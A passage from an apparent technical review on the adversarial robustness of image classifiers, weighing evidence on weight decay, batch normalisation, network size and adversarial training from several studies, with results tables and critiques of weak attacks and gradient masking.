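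They then repeated the test on a network with two hidden layers of ReLUs, using the same coefficients. Some versions had one layer of batch normalisation. They attacked the networks with the multi-step basic iterative method.

| Image width | Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with random noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | No | None | 98.0% | 93.0% | 66.7% |
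| 28 | Yes | None | 97.9% | 76.6% | 22.9% |
| 56 | No | None | 98.2% | 93.8% | 53.2% |
| 56 | Yes | None | 98.2% | 79.3% | 8.6% |
| 56 | No | 0.01 | 97.6% | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| 56 | Yes | 0.01 | 96.2% | 90.2% | 66.2% |
| 84 | No | None | 98.3% | 94.3% | 47.6% |
| 84 | Yes | None | 98.3% | 80.5% | 6.1% |
| 84 | No | 0.0225 | 97.0% | 95.7% | 87.9% |
| 84 | Yes | 0.0225 | 93.3% | 87.7% | 65.1% |

This is the clearest evidence yet that weight decay alone can make a network more robust. The networks in each pair had standard training and differed only in weight decay. At a width of 56 without batch normalisation, weight decay raised robust accuracy by 35 points and the share of clean accuracy kept under attack from 54% to 90%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

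At the original network size, adding batch normalisation to a single hidden layer hardly changed clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by 44 points. Weight decay still helped. At a width of 56, it raised the normalised network's robust accuracy by 58 points, more than it did for the network without batch normalisation. Only one hidden layer was normalised, so weight decay could still constrain the rest of the network. However, it lowered clean accuracy by two points at a width of 56 and five at 84, which were larger drops than without batch normalisation.

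These attacks were small. Galloway and colleagues had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of 1. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31 on a 0–1 scale, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to 0.031, or about 8 levels out of 255. The usual limit for MNIST is 0.3, nearly ten times larger. The attack on the two-layer network also took 100 steps of 0.001, so a pixel could reach the limit of 0.1 only if its gradient never changed sign. The true robust accuracies may therefore be somewhat lower.

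The way they enlarged the images probably helped weight decay too. For the linear classifier, they used an interpolation method that copies pixels, so doubling the width turns each pixel into a block of four identical ones. The four weights then affect the score of an unaltered image only through their sum. Standard training changes all four by the same amount, so the random differences between them remain, and an attacker can exploit those differences by changing the four copies separately. Weight decay removes the differences without affecting the classification of ordinary images. It does the same in the networks that Melamed and co-authors studied, whose training data also left some directions unused.

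That would explain why weight decay restored robustness with so little loss of accuracy. Neighbouring pixels in a real high-resolution photograph are similar but not identical, and a classifier may need the detail in their differences. Removing the weights on those differences could then reduce its accuracy.

### Batch normalisation on CIFAR-10

For colour images, Galloway and colleagues trained VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers, and a 28-layer WideResNet. The version of the WideResNet with less batch normalisation used Fixup, a method of setting the starting weights, and still had one normalised layer. They attacked the networks using PGD with 20 steps.

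| Network | Batch normalisation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with random noise | Accuracy under PGD | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 8 layers | No | 87.9% | 79% | 52.9% | 60% |
| VGG, 8 layers | Yes | 88.7% | 73% | 35.7% | 40% |
| WideResNet | One layer | 94.6% | 69% | 20.3% | 21% |
| WideResNet | Throughout | 95.9% | 58% | 14.9% | 16% |

The figure of 52.9% can't be compared directly with the Madry network's 45.8%, because the attacks were of very different sizes. The perturbation size here was 0.03 on normalised images whose pixel values ranged from about −2 to 2. On the 0–255 scale, that is 0.03 ÷ 4 × 255, or about 1.9 levels, whereas 0.03 on a 0–1 scale would be about 8 levels. Hou and Liu's results showed that accuracy at 2 levels is a poor guide to accuracy at 8.

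Galloway and colleagues also ran an L2 attack, but its results for VGG can't be right. They set its limit to 0.03 times the square root of the number of pixel values, which allows every change that the L∞ attack may make and many others. A well-executed L2 attack should therefore reduce accuracy at least as much. Yet VGG's accuracy under the L2 attack was 65.6% without batch normalisation and 59.7% with it, both higher than under the L∞ attack. The L2 attack must have missed many adversarial examples, so the six-point gap is weak evidence of how batch normalisation affects robustness.

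The L∞ result is more convincing because it recurs under other conditions. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, batch normalisation lowered the robust accuracy of an eight-layer VGG from 27% to 10%. In ready-made networks for ImageNet, a large set of photographs, it lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses) by 8.5 to 11 points under a tiny attack of about 0.6 of a level. The researchers had no record of how these networks had been trained, but batch normalisation lowered accuracy at all four depths they compared.

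They also checked whether masked gradients in the unnormalised ImageNet networks could explain the gap, by making adversarial examples on one network and trying them on another. Examples made on normalised networks did less harm to unnormalised ones than the reverse. This is evidence against masking but doesn't rule it out, because they didn't use an attack as thorough as AutoAttack.

Depth itself also affected robustness. After longer training on CIFAR-10, VGG networks without batch normalisation classified 55.6% of attacked images correctly with 8 layers, 53.7% with 11 and 40.3% with 13. With batch normalisation, the figures were 40.6%, 43.8% and 28.5%. Deeper VGG networks could not be trained without batch normalisation, at least from the usual starting weights.

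Depth did no such harm on MNIST. Galloway and colleagues trained fully connected networks of up to 60 layers. They report in the main text that robustness increased with depth without batch normalisation, but in an appendix they report little or no relationship. Depth alone doesn't seem to make a network fragile on an easy task.

The CIFAR-10 experiments show that removing batch normalisation makes a network less vulnerable to small attacks. None of them varied weight decay, so they don't show whether adding strong decay to the same network would help further. The large gain from decay was found only in the experiments on enlarged digits.

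### Why the same setting can help against one attacker and hurt against another

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied weight decay in a deeper network. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with each of 18 coefficients from 0.000001 to 0.01. They then attacked the trained networks at ε = 8, using a transfer attack built on ten other networks and a query attack limited to 500 attempts per image. Selected results for a single network show the pattern.

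| Weight-decay coefficient | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 88% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| 0.00001 | 88% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 94% | 1% | 32% |
| 0.0005 (the usual setting) | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| 0.002 | 93% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.004 | 91% | 1% | 27% |
| 0.008 | 84% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |

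Reducing weight decay made the network much harder to fool with perturbations transferred from another network, but lowered clean accuracy by about seven points. Zimmer and Karame attribute the robustness to a less smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient changes faster as the image changes. A perturbation transfers if it points in a harmful direction for both the attacker's network and the target. Smooth networks tend to have similar gradients, so they share harmful directions. With little regularisation, the target's loss is more irregular, and its gradients point in different directions from those of the attacker's network.

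A query attacker searches the target itself, so similarity to other networks is irrelevant. What matters is how far away the nearest adversarial example is. Suppose that the loss must rise by an amount c before the network makes a mistake, and let g be the gradient at the image. If the loss rose in a straight line, the attacker would need a perturbation of length c/‖g‖. If it curves upwards, a smaller one may be enough. The guaranteed minimum that Zimmer and Karame quote is

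c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

where σ is now the greatest curvature of the loss around the image. With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the minimum is 0.8 if σ = 0.1 but only 0.2 if σ = 0.4. A smoother network should therefore do better against queries, and more weight decay should help to the extent that it makes the network smoother.

The table only partly supports this account. Zimmer and Karame conclude that increasing weight decay improves robustness to query attacks, but the single network shows no such trend. Its accuracy moved between 23% and 34% over most of the weight decay range and dropped to 16% at the two strongest settings.

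The reported gain appears mainly in groups of networks that learn from separate parts of the data and average their scores. With seven such networks, raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.000001 to 0.001 increased accuracy under the query attack from 34% to 48%. But clean accuracy rose by the same 14 points, from 74% to 88%. The attack lowered accuracy by 40 points in both cases, so weight decay may simply have helped the networks classify better.

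The transfer results may also have a simpler explanation. The attacker's ten networks all used the usual training settings, and the attack may transfer less well to a target trained with different settings, however smooth that target is. This could also explain why accuracy under the transfer attack rose again slightly at the strongest coefficients, which should have made the target smoother. An attacker who guessed that the defender had used very weak decay could train similar networks and might then do much better.

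The query figures also overstate robustness, because a longer search or a white-box attack would break many of the images that survive the limit of 500 attempts. For instance, the standard ResNet-18 that Hou and Liu tested got no images right against PGD at the same perturbation size.

The sweep helps to interpret the failed WideResNet. ResNet-18, which normally has batch normalisation throughout, was still 79% accurate on clean images at 20 times the usual weight decay coefficient, so a large increase in decay need not ruin such a network. Zimmer and Karame also found that raising the learning rate weakened the single network against transfer attacks much as raising weight decay did. Its accuracy under attack fell from 48% at a learning rate of 0.0001 to zero at 0.02. This fits the idea that weight decay in a normalised network acts partly like a higher learning rate.

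### Robustness that appears late in training

All the arguments for weight decay assume that letting the weights grow harms robustness. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, reported a result that seems to contradict this. They trained networks on unaltered images for far longer than usual and attacked them with PGD throughout. Accuracy on ordinary test images levelled off early, and much later accuracy under attack began to rise, which they called delayed robustness.

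The name follows grokking, in which a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data perfectly. For example, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation began to rise after about 10,000 training steps, and after 200,000 it was almost as high as the clean accuracy.

Humayun and colleagues explain this using the linear pieces that make up a ReLU network. Each unit switches on or off at a surface in the space of images, and the network is linear between these surfaces. They counted the units that switch within a small neighbourhood of an image. The number fell early in training, rose, and then fell again as the surfaces moved away from the images and gathered near the decision boundary. Robustness appeared during the second fall, when the network became linear over a larger area around each image.

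A network can be linear around an image and still not be robust there, because an adversarial example can be very close to the image if the linear piece has a steep gradient. The surfaces could move away from the image while the decision boundary stayed where it was.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cause for the movement. In many trained networks, a few internal values grow to be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Suppose a unit's weight vector has length 1 and gives a weight of 0.1 to a value of 1,000. That value contributes 100 to the unit's input, so no small change to the other values can switch the unit on or off. Connections that skip layers carry the value forward, so it has the same effect on later layers.

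To test this, they set the four largest values to zero in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. (A transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches.) The share of its answers that stayed the same under attack fell from 40% to 22%, but only to 39% when they set four random values to zero instead. Removing the largest values also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 72% to 59%, so part of the damage was general. The network depends on these values, but this doesn't establish that they make it robust in a useful sense.

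Weight decay might work against this process, since large weights make it easier to produce large internal values. According to Fahradyan and colleagues, Humayun and colleagues found that weight decay postpones the changes in the linear pieces that accompany delayed robustness. In their own experiments, Fahradyan and colleagues set weight decay to zero for all but the simplest networks, and they left batch normalisation out of their ResNet-18 because it undoes delayed robustness. If the effect is real, weight decay would be unhelpful in very long training, though batch normalisation would still be harmful.

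There are good reasons to doubt the size of the reported robustness. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Humayun and colleagues plotted attacks with ε from 0.06 to 0.20. Their step size of 0.0156 is almost exactly 4/255, which suggests that pixel values ran from 0 to 1. If so, the limits on how far an attack could change each pixel ranged from 15 to 51 levels out of 255. Near-perfect robustness to such attacks would far exceed what the Madry network achieved at 8 levels with adversarial training. Their attack also took only ten steps, which can move a pixel by about 40 levels in total, so it could not reach the largest limit.

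Masked gradients could produce the same result. Without weight decay, a network that already fits its training images can keep lowering its loss by making its scores larger. After 200,000 steps, the scores may be large enough to mask the gradients. Weight decay would postpone this, as it reportedly postpones delayed robustness.

Fahradyan and colleagues addressed that worry by using AutoAttack, whose second attack does not depend on the scale of the scores, and robust accuracy still rose late in training. But their ε for CIFAR-10 was 0.0025, which is about 0.6 of a level if the images were on a 0–1 scale and even less if they were normalised. That is at least 24 times smaller than the attacks plotted for the earlier ResNet-18. For MNIST they used 0.03, a tenth of the usual limit. They also ran the gradient-based attacks for 10 steps each instead of AutoAttack's usual 100.

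The confirmed effect is modest. Even with its largest values intact, the vision transformer changed 60% of its answers under attack, presumably at the same ε of 0.0025. The eight-layer VGG without batch normalisation had 53% robust accuracy against perturbations about three times as large, though under a weaker attack. Training two ResNet-18s for 200,000 steps, one with weight decay and one without, and running AutoAttack on both at ε = 8 would show whether long training or small weights does more for robustness at the usual perturbation size.

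## Are smaller or larger networks more robust after ordinary training?

The small networks of 2018 differed from the Madry network in size, weight decay and probably the details of adversarial training. Comparing large and small networks that all had standard training is one way to isolate the effect of size. If Galloway and colleagues were right that surplus capacity hurts robustness, the larger networks should be easier to fool.

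Researchers have compared smaller and larger networks many times, with conflicting results. The comparison is difficult partly because standard training leaves little robustness to compare. The standard ResNet-18 that Hou and Liu attacked on CIFAR-10 had lost nearly all its accuracy by ε = 4. Among networks like this one, a difference between sizes can appear only if the perturbations are very small or the attack fails to find most of the adversarial examples within the perturbation limit.

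### Wider networks against one-step attacks

Mądry and colleagues varied network width on both datasets. On MNIST they started with a convolutional network with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and a fully connected layer of 64 units, then repeatedly doubled all three numbers. On CIFAR-10 they compared a ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times wider. The attacks had the usual limits, 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10.

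After standard training, the larger networks were better at withstanding FGSM, a weak attack, especially at smaller ε. But PGD reduced accuracy to zero at every size, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out in its account of these results, so no size was robust at these values of ε.

Even against FGSM, size didn't help much when ε was large. After four doublings in size from the smallest network, an MNIST network with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 fully connected units classified 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% of images perturbed with FGSM. Clean accuracy also rose with size, so part of the benefit of size may have come from better classification overall.

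Mądry and colleagues also found that as capacity increased, perturbations made on one network were less likely to fool another, because the two networks' gradients became less alike. Someone who tested only with transfer attacks could therefore conclude that large networks are robust, even if white-box attacks would fool all of them.

### An intermediate size on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran a similar test on Inception v3, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolutional layer by factors from 0.5 to 2. The number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its number of filters times the number in the previous layer, so the largest network had roughly 16 times as many weights as the smallest.

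Clean accuracy kept rising with network size, so Kurakin and colleagues compared the share of clean accuracy that each network kept under attack instead of comparing robust accuracies. Among the networks with standard training, one of intermediate size kept the largest share. The researchers suggested that networks may become more robust as they grow until they are large enough to overfit in some way. Of the results for image classifiers, this peak at intermediate size comes closest to supporting the claim that surplus capacity makes networks less robust.

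However, the retained share can fall as a network grows even if no picture becomes easier to attack. Suppose a network classifies 70 of 100 photographs correctly and still classifies 21 of those correctly under attack, a retained share of 30%. A wider network classifies five more photographs correctly, but so narrowly that the attack succeeds on all five. It still classifies the same 21 correctly under attack, but that is now 21 of 75, or 28%. This effect could explain part of the decline at large sizes.

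The attacks also varied greatly in effectiveness. The table shows accuracy under attack for the normal-size Inception v3, which was about 78% accurate on clean images.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

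All three attacks have the same limit on how much they can change each pixel. The last row therefore shows that nearly all the images that survived the other two attacks at ε = 16 had adversarial examples within that limit. Accuracy under the one-step attack even rose between ε = 8 and ε = 16, which is a common sign that an attack is failing. The strongest attack left enough correct answers for a meaningful comparison of network sizes only at the smallest perturbation size.

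In a separate test, Kurakin and colleagues made the network deeper by adding two blocks of layers. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 78.4% to 78.7%, but accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 2 rose from 30.8% to 33.5%. The share of clean accuracy retained under attack rose from 39% to 43%. This comparison is fairer than most because clean accuracy was almost equal, and it favours the larger network, though only against a weak attack.

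### How shrinking gradients can mislead

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) argued that large networks only appear to be robust. They took a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, made it wider in steps, and trained each version on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They attacked only the images that each network classified correctly, so their measure is the same as the retained share.

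Sun and colleagues found that wider networks kept more of their accuracy under FGSM and PGD, but that this advantage disappeared under Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack. They concluded that extra capacity brings no real robustness. They also found that the median gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shrank as the networks grew.

A small gradient need not mean that the decision boundary is far away. Take a network with two classes, let m be the score of the right class minus the score of the wrong one, and let p be the probability that the network gives to the right class. The gradient of the usual loss is then

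∇ₓL = −(1 − p) ∇ₓm

If m = 5, then 1 − p is about 0.0067. Tripling all the network's scores leaves the boundary where it was and makes ∇ₓm three times as long, but it also raises m to 15 and lowers 1 − p to about 0.0000003. As a result, the gradient of the loss becomes more than 7,000 times shorter.

FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient stops them only when rounding errors distort it, as in gradient masking. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the network's answer. It follows the gradient of the score difference m instead of the loss, and that gradient doesn't vanish as the network becomes more confident. The attack is therefore also gradient-based, although Sun and colleagues contrast it with "gradient-based" attacks.

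In another experiment, they enlarged the training set instead of the network, and the gradients also shrank. They traced this to the networks' confidence, which had risen to nearly 100%. They argued that this was not gradient masking, because they had added no defensive mechanism. However, large scores can mask gradients even when nobody intends it.

Masking is a plausible explanation for the results on width, but the experiment doesn't establish it. FGSM and PGD were L∞ attacks and the Carlini–Wagner attack was an L2 attack, so wider networks could resist one kind of change better but not the other. The Carlini–Wagner attack also normally has no fixed limit on the size of the change. Sun and colleagues reported how often it failed, but the size of the changes it needed would have been a better measure of robustness.

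### A check for failing attacks

Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, tested whether failing attacks explain why studies disagree about the effect of network size on robustness. They used a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and gave ten sizes of each network standard training. The sizes ranged from too small to fit all the training images to larger than needed to fit them.

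They attacked the networks with L2 perturbations of increasing size, first using PGD and then AutoAttack. They also ran Indicators of Attack Failure, a set of automatic checks for known faults in how a gradient attack searches. The larger networks were more robust under both attacks, and the checks revealed no fault that could explain the difference, so simple gradient masking is an unlikely explanation.

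This is better evidence than the 2019 result, and since both involve L2 attacks, the choice of distance alone can't explain why they differ. But Gupta and colleagues measured the error rate on attacked images without correcting for errors on clean ones, so part of the larger networks' advantage may come from classifying clean images better.

Training time can also differ with network size. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), the narrowest networks needed up to seven passes through the data to fit 99% of the training images, while the widest needed two. This difference affected measurements of how stable the networks' answers were.

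### Different designs of different sizes

Doubling the filters in a network keeps its design the same, but people who need a small network for a phone or a car usually choose a different design. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, compared such networks on semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel of a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They worried that if small networks were the most vulnerable, as Mądry and colleagues' results suggested, lightweight models in vehicles would be a safety problem.

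The usual score for this task is intersection over union. For the class "car", it is the number of pixels that both the network and the true labels mark as car, divided by the number that at least one of them marks as car. Arnab and colleagues divided each network's score under attack by its score on clean images, which is equivalent to a retained share.

One study tested one-step and multi-step attacks with ε from 0.25 to 32. On street scenes, two lightweight networks were affected about as much as Dilated-Net, which has about 128 million parameters (512.6 megabytes). The smaller of the two, E-Net, has about 400,000 (1.5 megabytes). Dilated-Net did better only under one-step attacks with ε of at least 4, when the changes to the image start to become visible. Adding a module to Dilated-Net raised its score on clean images but slightly reduced the share of that score it kept under attack.

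The dataset sometimes affected robustness more than the network did. At ε = 32, PSPNet, the most accurate network in the comparison, kept 2.5% of its clean score under FGSM on street scenes but 27.9% on general photographs. On the street scenes, one-step attacks seemed more effective than multi-step ones at large ε. This suggests that the multi-step attacks failed to find some adversarial examples, so the network rankings at those values of ε are unreliable.

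The two lightweight networks had custom designs with many connections that skip layers, which may have made up for their small size. Designs also differ in whether they use batch normalisation, which can itself change robustness. Arnab and colleagues therefore showed that a small network need not be unusually fragile, but not how shrinking a given network would affect its robustness.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) similarly reports that design mattered more than size among 18 ImageNet classifiers. Among networks of similar design, fooling the deeper ones took slightly larger L∞ perturbations. Across all 18, more accurate networks tended to be easier to fool, and the perturbation needed varied in proportion to the logarithm of the clean error rate. If the relationship is that regular, each halving of the error rate reduces the perturbation needed by roughly the same amount.

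Sun and colleagues found that a small convolutional network was more robust than two simpler models, logistic regression and a linear SVM. It kept more of its accuracy than they did under every attack on all three datasets. The linear models apparently did not have the strong weight decay that Galloway and colleagues used for theirs.

Outside image classification, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) tested about 2,200 configurations of networks that detect malicious internet traffic and found that those with fewer hidden layers were harder to fool.

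### Networks that use few of their weights

A network is compressible if it relies on only a small part of its parameters, so that engineers can delete the rest with little loss of clean accuracy. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) found that compressible networks are easier to attack, although one might expect them to behave like smaller, simpler networks.

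Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches some directions more than others. The stretching factors along a suitable set of perpendicular directions are called singular values. The square root of the sum of their squares is the Frobenius norm, which is also the Euclidean length of the layer's weights when they are listed as a single vector. The largest singular value determines how much the layer can magnify an L2 perturbation.

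Suppose a layer has a Frobenius norm of 10 and stretches 100 directions equally, so each singular value is 1. If it instead stretches only four directions equally, each of those singular values is 5, since 4 × 5² is also 100. An attacker who pushes the image along one of those four directions gets five times the effect. L2 weight decay penalizes both layers equally, because its penalty depends only on the Frobenius norm.

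A layer can also concentrate its weight in a few neurons. As with a linear classifier, the damage from an L∞ attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights, so a few neurons with very large sums give the attacker a lot of influence.

Barsbey and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much an attack can raise a two-class network's average loss. The limit is the size of the attack times a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. For every layer, this bound includes the Frobenius norm times a factor that grows as the layer's weight becomes more concentrated. A higher limit doesn't prove that an attacker can do more damage, so they needed experiments to show that concentration is harmful in practice.

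They first trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They penalized the sum of the singular values, which concentrated the weight in fewer directions, and rescaled the weights at every step to keep the Frobenius norm constant. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacker's perturbations also lined up more closely with the dominant directions and had a larger effect on the hidden layer, as the theory predicts.

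The main experiments used a fully connected network and a ResNet-18, both trained normally on CIFAR-10. The attacks used AutoPGD, the improved version of PGD in AutoAttack, at a quarter of the usual limits, or about 2 pixel levels for L∞ and 0.125 for L2. Robust accuracy fell as either kind of concentration increased. The share of clean accuracy retained under attack also fell, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the result. Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern in two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and it persisted with adversarial training.

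These experiments mostly compared networks before any weights were deleted, so they measured the effect of concentrating weight rather than of having few parameters. A small network that spreads its weight evenly would not have the weakness that concentration causes.

In one of their tests, raising the fixed Frobenius norm of the fully connected network without concentrating its weight made the network easier to fool. Gradient masking from larger scores can't explain this result, because it would have made the network look harder to fool. The result supports the idea that keeping weights small during training, as weight decay does, improves robustness, at least for a network of this kind.

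A penalty that shrinks weights can also concentrate them. Barsbey and colleagues describe both effects for group lasso, a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero. As the penalty grew stronger, the harm from concentration eventually outweighed the benefit of smaller weights. They also cite Feng and co-authors, who found that moderate sparsity can make a network more robust but extreme sparsity makes it fragile again. Both effects may have influenced the February network, since about 72% of its first-layer filters had dropped out.

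### Searching for a robust design

If design matters more than size, one could search for a design that is robust without adversarial training. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, did this for CIFAR-10 with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a network's design and keeps the versions that score best. They gave each candidate standard training for 10 to 30 minutes and then measured its clean accuracy C and the share A of those correct answers that survived FGSM at ε = 8. The score was

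F = 17CA/(C + 16A)

This is a weighted harmonic mean in which clean accuracy counts 16 times as much as the retained share. They used FGSM because a stronger attack would have reduced every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, leaving the algorithm no basis for choosing among them.

In early trials, some networks gave almost every image the same class. Such a network can keep a very large share of its few correct answers under attack, because its answer rarely changes. Valentim and colleagues called this a "robustness trap" and penalised any network that gave a single class to more than 90% of the images.

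They then trained the best design for longer and compared it with NSGA-Net, the earlier network their search started from. The figures are averages over ten trained copies of each.

| | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.37 million | 26.72 million |
| Clean accuracy | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Robust accuracy, FGSM, ε = 8 | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Retained share, FGSM, ε = 8 | 39.7% | 47.9% |
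| Retained share, PGD, ε = 8 | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Retained share, L2 PGD, size 0.5 | 0.3% | 8.7% |

NERO-Net was more accurate than the standard-trained network under FGSM despite its lower clean accuracy, but 20 steps of PGD defeated both. Selecting for resistance to FGSM mostly produced a network on which one-step attacks fail. The L2 result suggests a little real robustness, although 8.7% accuracy is worse than guessing, and the standard-trained networks were not tested with AutoAttack. Valentim and colleagues acknowledged that calling the network robust would be misleading.

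NERO-Net has about eight times as many parameters as NSGA-Net, but the two also differ in how their layers connect, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The search that produced NERO-Net did not favour a smaller network, even though it could remove layers and reduce the number of filters.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Most of the disagreement over whether smaller or larger image classifiers are more robust at the usual perturbation sizes comes from the use of weak attacks. At ε = 8, the strongest attacks reduced the accuracy of standard-trained networks to almost zero, both for Mądry and colleagues' networks and for Inception v3, NSGA-Net and NERO-Net. Large networks do better against FGSM at this ε mainly because FGSM more often fails to find adversarial examples that stronger attacks can find.

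Whether networks differ measurably in robustness depends on the perturbation size, ε. At small ε, networks can differ even under strong attacks, and in the best-checked comparison, by Gupta and colleagues, the larger networks were more robust. The size of their advantage is uncertain because the networks also differed in clean accuracy. But differences in clean accuracy can't explain every result, since the deeper Inception network was more robust at almost the same clean accuracy and NERO-Net was more robust at a lower one.

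Comparing networks on the same images would remove much of this uncertainty. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, which measured the L2 distance to the decision boundary for 100 CIFAR-10 test images that all the networks studied classified correctly. The distances were similar for a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet, and adversarial training mattered far more than a network's design or clean accuracy. However, both networks are large by the standards of 2018, so this is weak evidence about networks as small as CNN-L2.

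These experiments give little support to the claim that excess capacity in itself makes a network less robust. The main evidence for it is that networks of intermediate size were the most robust on ImageNet, but that result depends on measuring robustness as the share of accuracy retained under attack, and partly on attacks that missed most adversarial examples. However, none of the experiments compared networks of different sizes under weight decay as strong as Galloway and colleagues recommended, so they don't rule out that strong weight decay helps small networks more than large ones.

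## Why does adversarial training need large networks, and what does weight decay add to it?

Networks of every size fail against strong attacks at ε = 8 after standard training, but many keep a robust accuracy of 40% or more after adversarial training. Larger adversarially trained networks usually do better, which Mądry and colleagues explained by the shape of the boundary that a robust classifier has to fit. Later work shows that small networks are also hard to train adversarially, and that the choice of weight decay can matter more than doubling a network's width.

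### Separating boxes instead of points

In standard training, the network must learn a boundary that puts each training image on the correct side, while in adversarial training the boundary must keep the whole ε-ball around each image on the correct side. The ε-ball contains every picture the attacker could make from that image. For an L∞ attack, it is a box, or a square if the image has only two pixels.

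A boundary can separate the images and still cut through the boxes around them. Suppose one class has images at (0, 0) and (6, 0), and the other has a single image at (3, 1). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them. With ε = 1, the first two images become squares that reach up to height 1, and the third becomes a square that reaches down to height 0. No linear classifier can separate these squares, because a straight line with both lower squares on one side also has the gap between them on that side, and the upper square extends into the gap. A V-shaped boundary that dips between the lower squares does separate the classes, and a network with a few ReLUs can produce it.

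Mądry and colleagues concluded that a robust boundary may have to be much more complicated than an ordinary one, and so needs a network with more capacity. The extra capacity needed depends on the images and on ε. Even a linear classifier could be trained successfully to distinguish 3s from 7s on FGSM images at ε = 0.25.

### Small networks that learned nothing

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained networks of every size in their range against PGD with ε = 0.3. The small networks gave every image the same class, although they could learn to classify digits when trained on unaltered images. Larger networks had lower loss on attacked images. The network with 32 and 64 filters had scored 6.4% under FGSM after standard training. After PGD training, it classified 98.8% of clean images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they tried, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting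 points.

Adversarial training can lead a network to give the same answer for every image, because no attack can change that answer. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, on every image. Suppose another network gives the right class a probability of 90% on clean images, but an attack lowers this to 5%. Its loss on the attacked images is about 3.00, so the constant network does better in adversarial training even though it can't tell the classes apart. To get a loss below 2.30, a network has to learn patterns that survive the attack.

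Using a weaker attack in training did not solve the problem. At large ε, networks trained on FGSM images overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM makes. They did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD.

The failure isn't inevitable, since the small February network of Galloway and colleagues still reached 56% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after PGD training.

### Hard to fit or hard to train?

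A small network might fail because no setting of its weights is robust, or because training doesn't find the settings that are. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, found evidence for the second explanation. Training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and in adversarial training this gradient can jump. A tiny change in the weights can change which perturbation is worst, and the new perturbation may pull the weights in a different direction. For two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, Liu and colleagues proved the bound

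‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

where L_ε is the loss under attack, and A and B limit how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the image. The first term vanishes as the two settings approach each other. The second doesn't, and it grows with ε.

They illustrate this with a model that has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)), so θ should be negative. With ε = 0.6, the attacker can move x anywhere between 0.4 and 1.6. The worst input is 1.6 just above θ = 0 and 0.4 just below it, which gives the loss slopes of 0.8 and 0.2. The slope jumps at θ = 0 but is positive on both sides, so training still pushes θ below 0. With ε = 1.2, the two slopes are 1.1 and −0.1, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model's output doesn't depend on x.

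Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With a large ε, the gradients were small early in training and the weights hardly moved from their starting values. Late in training, the gradients stayed large and the weights kept fluctuating.

Adversarial training can also leave a narrow network stuck giving the same answer for every image. A ReLU that outputs zero for every image is dead, and adversarial training favours dead units because no perturbation affects them. If every unit in a layer dies, the later layers receive the same input whatever the image, and no gradient reaches the earlier layers to change this. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens when the network is narrow and ε is large.

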